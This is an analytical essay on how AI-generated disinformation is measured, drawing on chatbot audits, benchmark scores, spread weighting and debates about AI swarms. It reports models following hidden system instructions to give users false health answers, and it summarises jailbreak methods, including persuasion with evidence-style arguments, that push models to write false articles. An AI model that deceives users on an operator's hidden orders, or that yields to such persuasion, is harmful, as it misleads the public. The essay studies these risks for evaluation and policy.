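Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, audited chatbots built to mislead their own users. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer health questions falsely in an authoritative tone, then asked each model ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. Four models gave false answers every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 40% of the time. Developers have since replaced these models. Unlike a false article, such a chatbot reaches its users directly, so weights based on social media spread don't apply.

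### What a refusal costs an operator

Compliance rates are a good measure of a safeguard's strength under fixed conditions. Because the requests stay the same, a change in the rate usually reflects a change in the model or platform. For example, the repeated health audits showed that Copilot went from refusing all direct requests in 2023 to fulfilling 47% of them in 2025, while ChatGPT improved.

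The rate is a poorer guide to how much disinformation an operator could produce, because an operator can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the average number of attempts per usable post is

1 / p

or 1.1 for Ministral 14B, which complied with about 91% of requests on *InfoOps Bench*, and 7.6 for Claude Opus 5, which complied with 13.2%. If an attempt costs 2 cents, the cost of a usable post rises from about 2 cents to 15. This would hardly stop an operator with a budget.

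The calculation probably understates what the safeguard achieves, because attempts aren't independent. A model may refuse some claims every time, and repeated attempts give the developer more chances to notice the operator and close the account. But refusals achieve little if the operator can switch to a weaker model.

### Repeating claims already in circulation

NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* measures how often chatbots repeat false claims that are already spreading. Each audit uses ten claims from news about politics, health, international affairs and companies. Analysts put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a request for details that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to create misinformation. They classify each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation.

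NewsGuard audited 11 chatbots in January 2026 and found that they repeated false claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). It ran the audit again in May 2026 with the same chatbots and a new set of ten claims.

The trend depends on how the audit treats non-responses. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives these figures, from which the last two rows follow:

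| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Failed, if non-responses count as failures | 49% | 35% |

Chatbots repeated almost twice as many false claims, but also debunked more of them. NewsGuard has sometimes counted non-responses as failures, and by that measure the chatbots improved. But a non-response is harmless here because it gives someone spreading disinformation nothing to post, so the number of false claims repeated is the more relevant measure.

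Small changes between audits mean little, because each claim supplies a tenth of the answers. Replacing a claim that no chatbot repeats with one that every chatbot repeats would raise the overall rate by 10 percentage points. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, describe a claim from June 2025, when the overall rate was 28.5%. Six of 11 chatbots said yes when asked whether flight data showed that Chinese cargo planes had carried military aid to Iran. Established outlets such as *The Telegraph* had reported the claim, which may explain why so many chatbots accepted it. If chatbots generally repeat the most widely reported falsehoods more readily, counting all claims equally understates the harm. But chatbots also make mistakes about obscure claims on which few reliable sources exist, so the pattern may not hold generally.

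NewsGuard's total also combines different kinds of harm. A false answer to a neutral question misleads the person who asked, while a false article written for an operator does harm only if the operator finds readers for it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the mixture as reflecting how people use chatbots, but it doesn't follow that a third of real users want to create misinformation.

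For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard turned each of 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran into a neutral question and a leading one. They did not use malicious prompts. Six popular chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time in July 2026. NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines and found that the chatbots less often left a claim entirely unchallenged.

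Google objected that the queries were "rare" and unlike normal use, which is an argument about exposure. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers more ordinary questions. Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots about matters such as voter ID and asylum support every day for ten weeks. Across 22 questions, the chatbots gave some outdated or incomplete answers, but none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive civic questions. Neither test weights questions by how often people ask them.

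### How hard an article is to check

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the quality of false articles as well as their number. The researchers chose ten issues from recent news for each of six topics: health, politics, public safety, finance, identity groups and the environment. They then had seven models either invent a false article on each issue or distort a real one, using seven methods of getting the model to comply, for a total of 5,880 attempts.

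A judge model rates each valid article from 1 to 5 on five qualities: how many checkable claims it makes, how much harm it could do, how credible its sources look, how closely it resembles real journalism and how much work it would take to verify. The judge considers how the article appears to someone deciding whether to check it. With every term converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

VEX = SR × NR × (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅) / 5

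where SR is the share of attempts that produced an article in the required format, NR is the share that the model didn't refuse, and D₁ to D₅ are the average ratings.

For invented articles, plain requests had an SR of 42.1%, an NR of 31.9% and an average rating of 57.6%, which gives a score of 7.7%. The most effective method scored 69.0%. The scoring probably exaggerates this gap, because a refusal usually lacks the required format and so lowers both SR and NR. If every badly formatted answer was also a refusal, 31.9% of plain requests produced a usable article, and the score would be about 18% if refusals were penalized only once.

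The ratings add information that a compliance rate does not measure. One method, which uses evidence-style arguments to persuade the model, overcame refusals only 47.1% of the time, but its articles were the hardest to verify, with a rating of 79.2%. Another overcame refusals 70.2% of the time, but its articles rated 48.1% on the same measure. A test of compliance alone would rank the second method as clearly more harmful.

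Harm makes up a fifth of the average rating, so a harmless article that is hard to check can outscore a dangerous one that is easy to check. Huang and colleagues use equal weights for simplicity and say that fact-checkers and platforms could choose others. They also calculate scores for every combination of the five qualities, including harm alone.

Huang and colleagues designed their measure to capture the burden on fact-checkers. Generating an article cost 1.45 cents on average, and having an AI agent check it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. For the model that was cheapest to run, checking cost 169 times as much as generating. Articles that are harder to verify might also spread further, since Community Notes reduce a post's reposts much more when they appear early. But the researchers didn't post the articles, so they couldn't measure this.

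### Totals, topics and spread

| Test | What it covers | How the main results are grouped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *HarmBench* | Many kinds of misuse | By category, with all misinformation in one |
| Quelle and colleagues | Claims from state-backed outlets | One score per model |
| Anthropic's election tests | Elections and influence operations | Separate rates for each |
| Modi and colleagues | Six health claims | By platform and kind of request |
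| NewsGuard | Ten claims from the news | One total for all chatbots |
| Huang and colleagues | Six topics | By model and method |

None of these tests weights its results by expected spread, though some account for it crudely in what they include. NewsGuard, for example, tests only claims that are already circulating, but it counts a claim seen by millions of people the same as one seen by a few thousand.

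Small samples are one obstacle to reporting by topic. NewsGuard's ten claims cover four subject areas, so each area has two or three claims per audit. A weekly sample from *InfoOps Bench* has 50 claims, or about ten each if divided among five topics. Asking more chatbots about the same claims doesn't solve this, because the result would still depend on which claims the testers picked. *VEX-Bench* has larger samples, with 980 attempts per topic, or 140 for each model. These cover only ten issues per topic, but they would be enough for a first comparison of how readily models write about health, politics and finance.

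### The rules on what developers test

Developers' safety policies and regulation also influence what gets tested. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks, included persuasion as a tracked category, but the April 2025 version removed it. OpenAI now tracks only risks that it considers plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse, which produce the influence operation reports. OpenAI therefore moved much of its work on persuasion from testing before release to monitoring afterwards.

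In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model meets the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company's experiments on policy, finance and health measure this kind of ability. A model could write thousands of false articles on request and remain below the threshold if they persuaded few people.

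The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the code defines to include distorting the beliefs of large populations through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, which they can't do from a compliance rate alone. OpenAI signed the code, so it has agreed to assess manipulation even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

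## Whether weighting test results by expected spread would improve them

This example uses invented figures to show what a spread-weighted score would do. A tester asks each of two models for 100 false articles about politics and 100 about health. Model A writes 60 of the political articles and 20 of the health articles. Model B writes 20 of the political articles and 70 of the health articles.

| Scoring | Weights (politics, health) | Model A | Model B | Worse model |
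| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain count | 1, 1 | 80 | 90 | B |
| Weighted by spread | 3, 1 | 200 | 130 | A |
| Weighted by spread and harm per exposure | 3, 5 | 280 | 410 | B |

The second row assumes that a false political article gets three times as many exposures as a false health article. The third row also assumes that each exposure to a false health article does five times as much harm as an exposure to a false political article. Weighting by spread reverses the ranking, and adding harm per exposure reverses it again. If both assumptions are right, a tester would get a more accurate ranking from the unweighted count than from weighting by spread alone.

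The general rule follows from the formula for expected harm. Let w_P and w_H be the full weights for politics and health, meaning exposures per item multiplied by harm per exposure. Model A is worse when

60w_P + 20w_H > 20w_P + 70w_H

40w_P > 50w_H

w_P / w_H > 1.25

A writes 40 more political articles than B and 50 fewer health articles, so A is worse only if a political article does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a health article. The tester only needs to know whether the ratio of the two weights is above or below 1.25, not the exact weights. If political articles spread three times as far as health articles, B is worse when an exposure to a health article does more than 2.4 times (3 ÷ 1.25) as much harm as an exposure to a political one.

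Every pair of models has its own threshold. Suppose model C writes 55 political articles and 22 health articles. A writes five more political articles than C and two fewer health articles, so A is worse than C whenever the ratio is above 0.4. Very rough weights may be good enough to compare A with C but not A with B.

### Averages that depend on one post

The weight of 3 has to come from somewhere, and the obvious method is to average the views of past false posts on each topic. Here are ten invented posts per topic, in order of views:

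| | Views of each post | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 40, 60, 80, 110, 150, 200, 260, 400, 700, 28,000 | 3,000 | 175 |
| Health | 50, 70, 90, 120, 160, 210, 300, 500, 1,500, 7,000 | 1,000 | 185 |

The ratio of the political mean to the health mean is 3. Without the most viewed political post, the political mean falls to 222 and the ratio to 0.22, low enough to make B worse than A. The median health post has slightly more views than the median political post, with or without that post.

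Real data are about as lopsided. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025) examines 500 false tweets about the war in Ukraine, which users retweeted 877,579 times, or 1,755 times each on average. The median was only 628 even among tweets hostile to Russia, the group that spread best.

A larger sample helps, but it has to be much larger. Suppose that on both topics one post in 1,000 gets a million views and the rest get 1,000 each, so the true ratio of average views is 1. For each topic, a sample of 1,000 posts has a 37% chance of including no big posts, a 37% chance of including one, and a 26% chance of including two or more. More than half the time, one topic will seem to spread at least about twice as far as the other. With 100,000 posts per topic, the typical error in the ratio falls to about 7%, but few datasets of false posts are that large once researchers divide them by topic. Leaving out the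 biggest posts would make the averages steadier, but it would also remove most of the exposures that the weight is supposed to represent.

Some operators rely on this uneven spread. City Desk's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025) describes Operation Overload, a Russian campaign that puts news outlets' logos on fake videos. A researcher told the site that the operation achieves its goal if one video in 100 catches on. Volume matters to such an operator because each additional video is another chance for one to catch on. The spread weight is then the average spread per video, so the argument supports multiplying the number of videos by the weight rather than choosing between them.

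### Differences within a topic

Posts on one topic usually differ from each other far more than the topics differ on average. Suppose false political posts average 3,000 views with a standard deviation of 30,000, and false health posts average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10,000. If there are equally many of each, the share of the variation in views that topic explains is

R² = 1,000² / (1,000² + (30,000² + 10,000²) / 2) ≈ 0.002

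or about 0.2%. (Each topic's average is 1,000 views from the overall average of 2,000.) Knowing the topic tells a tester almost nothing about how far one article will spread, even though the average ratio of 3 is correct.

Spread is hard to predict even with much more information than an article's topic. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict the size of Twitter cascades before they began, using data on the content, the user and how well identical content had done before. Their best model explained less than half of the variation in size. In simulations, small errors in judging an item's quality made prediction much worse. They also describe earlier research in which features of the content added little once the model included the poster's past success. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) reports that follower counts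 are among the best predictors in many Twitter studies. A tester doesn't know who will post an article, and so lacks this information about the poster.

A defender of weighting can answer that a score only needs to be right on average. In the same earlier research, the model explained only about a third of the variation in size between individual cascades, but the average of its predictions almost perfectly matched the average actual size. For a language model that thousands of people use to write thousands of false articles, the individual errors would mostly cancel out.

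But they cancel out only if a model's articles are typical of their topic, and safeguards make that unlikely. Model A might refuse every request about stolen elections and write all 60 of its political articles about obscure local disputes. A weight based on the average political falsehood would then overstate how far A's articles would spread. Testers could reduce this problem by using narrower categories, such as election fraud, but they would have fewer past posts for estimating each weight.

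### Weights go out of date

*Friends as Sensors* (2026) shows how quickly reach on X can change. Among well-connected users, views of posts by those who shared mostly right-leaning news sources rose steadily during the 2024 US presidential campaign, while views of left-leaning and neutral users' posts stayed level. Among randomly selected users, views of right-leaning users' posts didn't rise. The paper concludes that attention became concentrated on a few central accounts, but it does not establish whether the ranking algorithm or the audience caused this. The study covered ordinary posts rather than known falsehoods, but a weight for political posts based on expected spread would have changed during the campaign, and the size of the change would have depended on which users the researchers sampled.

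Measured prevalence can also change because reviewers label content differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a rise in the prevalence of bullying on Facebook, and of nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram. The company attributes this largely to better training for reviewers, which changed how they labelled samples. An evaluator who based weights on these figures would have raised the weights for those categories even if people saw no more of the content.

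In the example, if the spread weight for politics fell from 3 to 1 between two annual tests, A would go from worse than B to better than B without either model changing. Testers can deal with this by publishing the unweighted results for each topic, so that anyone can rescore old tests with new weights and easily tell whether a score changed because of the models or the platform. But they would still need to publish the score with a date and the name of a platform.

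### What developers and operators would do about it

If the weights were published, developers could see which refusals would improve their score most. Suppose A's developer trains it to write only 10 political articles instead of 60 but neglects health, where the number rises from 20 to 60. The spread-weighted score improves from 200 to 90, but a score that also includes harm per exposure worsens from 280 to 330. Plain counts also encourage selective refusal, since the simplest way to lower a count is to refuse whichever requests are easiest to recognise.

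Operators could react too, by moving to topics where models refuse less, though this depends on what they want. A government that wants to weaken support for Ukraine gains little from articles about miracle diets, but an agency like LKM Company, which rewrote the same stories with opposite slants, could change topic easily. An operator might also present a political claim as a health claim, as often happened during the pandemic.

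The evidence of adaptation so far concerns methods more than topics. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has a section titled "Beyond Brute Force" on the changing tactics of Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation. Nobody seems to have shown that an operator changed topic because a model refused a request. A minimum standard for every topic would guard against such a change anyway, because developers could not neglect any topic and still meet the standard.

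### Human-made posts as a guide to model output

Spread weights would have to come mostly from human-made posts. As the comparison on X showed, these weights carry over to AI-generated posts if AI origin changes reach by the same factor on every topic, but no study has tested whether it does. Harm per exposure may also differ between AI-generated and human-made posts. Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-generated misleading posts seemed less believable and less harmful than other misleading posts, though their labels came from a language model rather than readers. If they are right and the gap differs by topic, weights that combine spread and harm per exposure would be wrong when based on human-made posts, even if the spread weights were correct.

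Equal weights are also an assumption about AI-generated posts, with even less evidence behind them. This is a fair defence of weighting by expected spread for posts on social media, but it is less convincing for channels that the old data don't cover. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools made by Google and Microsoft passed on some of its false claims. Records of reposts don't include people who heard the story from a chatbot.

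### Is supply the constraint?

Any weighted score still depends on how many articles a model writes, and some researchers think that number hardly matters. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that a larger supply of misinformation would increase consumption only if misinformation were scarce or if people who wanted it couldn't find it. They see no evidence of either. False stories are free and plentiful, and people who want them care more about the general narrative than the details, so one story can easily replace another.

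On this view, if a model doubles the number of false articles, each may get half as many readers. Total exposures would then stay the same, and the model would add almost no harm. Using a spread weight estimated before the increase would double the estimated harm, because the weight is based on each article's earlier readership.

They also think better writing would change little. Reliable news is so much more common that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to shift the balance toward misinformation. They add that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media and that the effects could be larger elsewhere.

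In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested a similar view against the 2024 elections. They reviewed 78 uses of AI that *Wired* had collected. Half involved no intent to deceive. They estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count of misinformation about the US election in which cheap fakes, such as slowed-down or selectively cut videos, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. They argue that extra misinformation competes for the attention of partisans who already agree with it.

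Their cost estimate is persuasive for a single video but less informative about volume. At $300 each, 10,000 fakes would cost $3 million. The false articles in *VEX-Bench* cost 1.45 cents each to generate, so 10,000 would cost $145. Text is cheaper than video with or without AI, so the comparison isn't exact, but an operator who needs thousands of items saves much more with AI than one who needs a single fake. The two sides disagree about whether thousands of items achieve anything. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that the collection may be missing many cases, and they set aside financial scams, where they think more sophisticated fakes could be more convincing.

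Later reviews have mostly agreed with them about elections. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that the large effects people predicted for 2024 did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Most campaigns that developers have exposed also had small audiences, which fits this view.

The explanation is less settled. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a different paper from the one on DC Weekly, disputes that cost, quality and distribution are the main limits on deepfakes. It finds that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and reputational damage, and that social context strongly affects whether content catches on. If that is right, a change in the law or in what audiences tolerate could increase the harm even if distribution did not get cheaper.

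### Many accounts and apparent consensus

The main argument on the other side concerns accounts. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. By their definition, the agents also adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. The researchers expect such swarms to create a false consensus. People judge what to believe partly by what others seem to believe, and they give more weight to a shared view when the people who hold it seem to have reached it independently.

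Some arithmetic shows why that appearance matters. Suppose a reader assumes that each commenter is right 60% of the time about a yes-or-no question. One commenter's opinion should multiply the reader's odds by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Ten independent commenters who agree should multiply them by

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

which takes a reader from 50% confidence to 98%. If a single operator runs all ten accounts, the reader has at most one opinion to go on and should stop at 60%.

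Volume then raises harm per exposure instead of reach. A spread weight, which reflects only exposures, would miss this.

One experiment provides some support for the mechanism. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed questions in a group chat with three AI agents. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest and most when all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. The differences were smaller on questions of value. However, the main measure counted movement in either direction, and some participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted suspected coordination and became more certain of their original view. People who faced three opponents also read more opposing arguments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of apparent agreement among the agents.

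In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AI agents in a group. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape and saw each other's descriptions, so a common way of describing it could develop.

| Share of agents | Agreement at the end, compared with an all-human group |
| --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
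| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | about 4% higher |

When there were few agents, the group settled on descriptions like those people use, but when agents made up 75% of the group, it settled on theirs. Agents that made up a third of the group still contributed 60.7% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. A weaker model at the same share had much less influence. Influence therefore depended on the model's ability as well as the agents' share of the group, and it was not proportional to that share. But nobody had a stake in how to describe a shape, and people may be much harder to sway on politics.

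Field evidence is only beginning to appear. A ChinaTechNews.com report, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes campaigns in which hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts on several platforms and filled them with posts, with hardly any human involvement. US officials and security researchers traced them to Iran, China and two Israeli companies. The operators used freely available Chinese models, mostly with safeguards switched off. The officials and researchers called the campaigns crude, but nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans. That suggests agents can help find an audience, which sceptics regard as the expensive part. The report doesn't say how many views the posts got or whether they changed anyone's mind.

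As far as anyone can tell, these campaigns don't meet the full definition of a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. Schroeder and colleagues also call the harms they describe conditional. Their main historical example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts during the 2016 US election. Only 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of its content, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human work, which AI could reduce. A sceptic could say the example shows that even large numbers of fake accounts achieve little.

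The stories that Storm-1516 invented about Zelensky give each side some support. In the interview that Jackson and Hendrix published, Linvill and Patrick Warren, who directs the Clemson group with him, say they measured the effect of 11 stories. Each contained a distinctive word, such as "yacht" or "Cartier", that people had hardly ever used in posts about Zelensky. In the week after a story appeared, an average of 8% of all posts on X about Zelensky concerned it, though some of those posts may have been debunking it. Demand alone can't explain a sudden conversation about an invented purchase, so new supply evidently can have an effect. But this effect took only 11 stories in a year and a half, and influencers passed them to communities that were ready to believe them. This supports the sceptics' view that distribution matters more than quantity.

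The sceptics have the better evidence about articles and images. The swarm argument does little to support counting articles, because it is about whether a model can run many convincing accounts for a long time, which an article count doesn't test. City Desk's report suggests a better defence of counting. Operation Overload seems partly intended to waste fact-checkers' time, and each fake they have to check takes up their time even if nobody else sees it.

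### Other ways to report the results

The simplest alternative is to publish a separate result for each topic and no total. Readers would see that A writes 60% of the political articles and 20% of the health articles while B writes 20% and 70%, and could apply their own weights. If one model does worse on every topic, it is worse under any positive weights, so nobody needs to estimate them. This is less common with more topics. If each model had an even chance of doing better on each topic, independently of the others, one model would do worse on every topic half the time with two topics, but less than 2% of the time with seven. Real models that refuse one kind of request probably refuse others, so the true figure should be higher. A company or regulator that has to choose between A and B would still not have an answer.

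A range of weights is sometimes enough to rank A and B. The invented weight of 3 is much higher than the evidence on politics and health suggests. The estimates by Drolsbach and colleagues imply that misleading political posts on X got about 0.8 times as many views as health posts (0.44 ÷ 0.55) and perhaps 1.1 times as many reposts. In the pandemic cascades, the two topics had almost equal numbers of reposts. B is worse than A at any weight between 0.8 and 1.1. That ranking would reverse only if an exposure to a political falsehood did at least 1.1 to 1.6 times as much harm as an exposure to a health falsehood.

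However, with 100 requests per topic, sampling error alone could put the threshold anywhere from about 0.85 to 1.9, even if every request is an independent trial. An evaluator could conclude only that B is probably worse. For this pair of models, more requests would help more than better data on spread.

Limits based on severity avoid the need for a total. Suppose 10 of the 100 health requests ask for claims that could kill, such as advice to abandon cancer treatment, and a model may write at most one of them. If A writes five and B writes none, A fails and B passes, although B writes far more health articles overall. Meta already does something similar. It says it concentrates enforcement on the most severe violations, and it reports prevalence separately.

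Someone has to decide which claims are severe. A method like Full Fact's, which considers what people might do if they believed a claim, is better suited to this than topic labels. The tests would also need to be larger. A model that writes such an article in 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of writing none in ten. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 attempts in which the model writes none. A limit also can't be used to choose between two models that both pass.

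The most ambitious option is to test whole campaigns, including distribution. Anthropic's tests on simulated platforms are a start. Schroeder and colleagues call for standard persuasion "stress-tests" of new models. They also propose putting AI agents into artificial social networks that copy a real platform's connections, posting patterns and recommendation system. They intend this simulation to improve the detection of swarms, but it could also measure how many accounts a model keeps active, how many simulated users it reaches and what each exposure costs. Repeating it with a freely available model would give a rough estimate of marginal harm.

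Such a test could also detect help that produces no false article. DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. Counting false articles would miss that help, even if the count were weighted by expected spread.

It is hard to know whether the simulated audience behaves like a real one. Testers could check by replaying known operations. A simulation in which LKM Company's 70 websites drew more readers than Storm-1516's yacht story would clearly be wrong. Even a simulation that passed this check would be incomplete, because some of the most successful operations reached people through channels that a simulated social network leaves out, such as an FM station in Bangui and schools in Peru.
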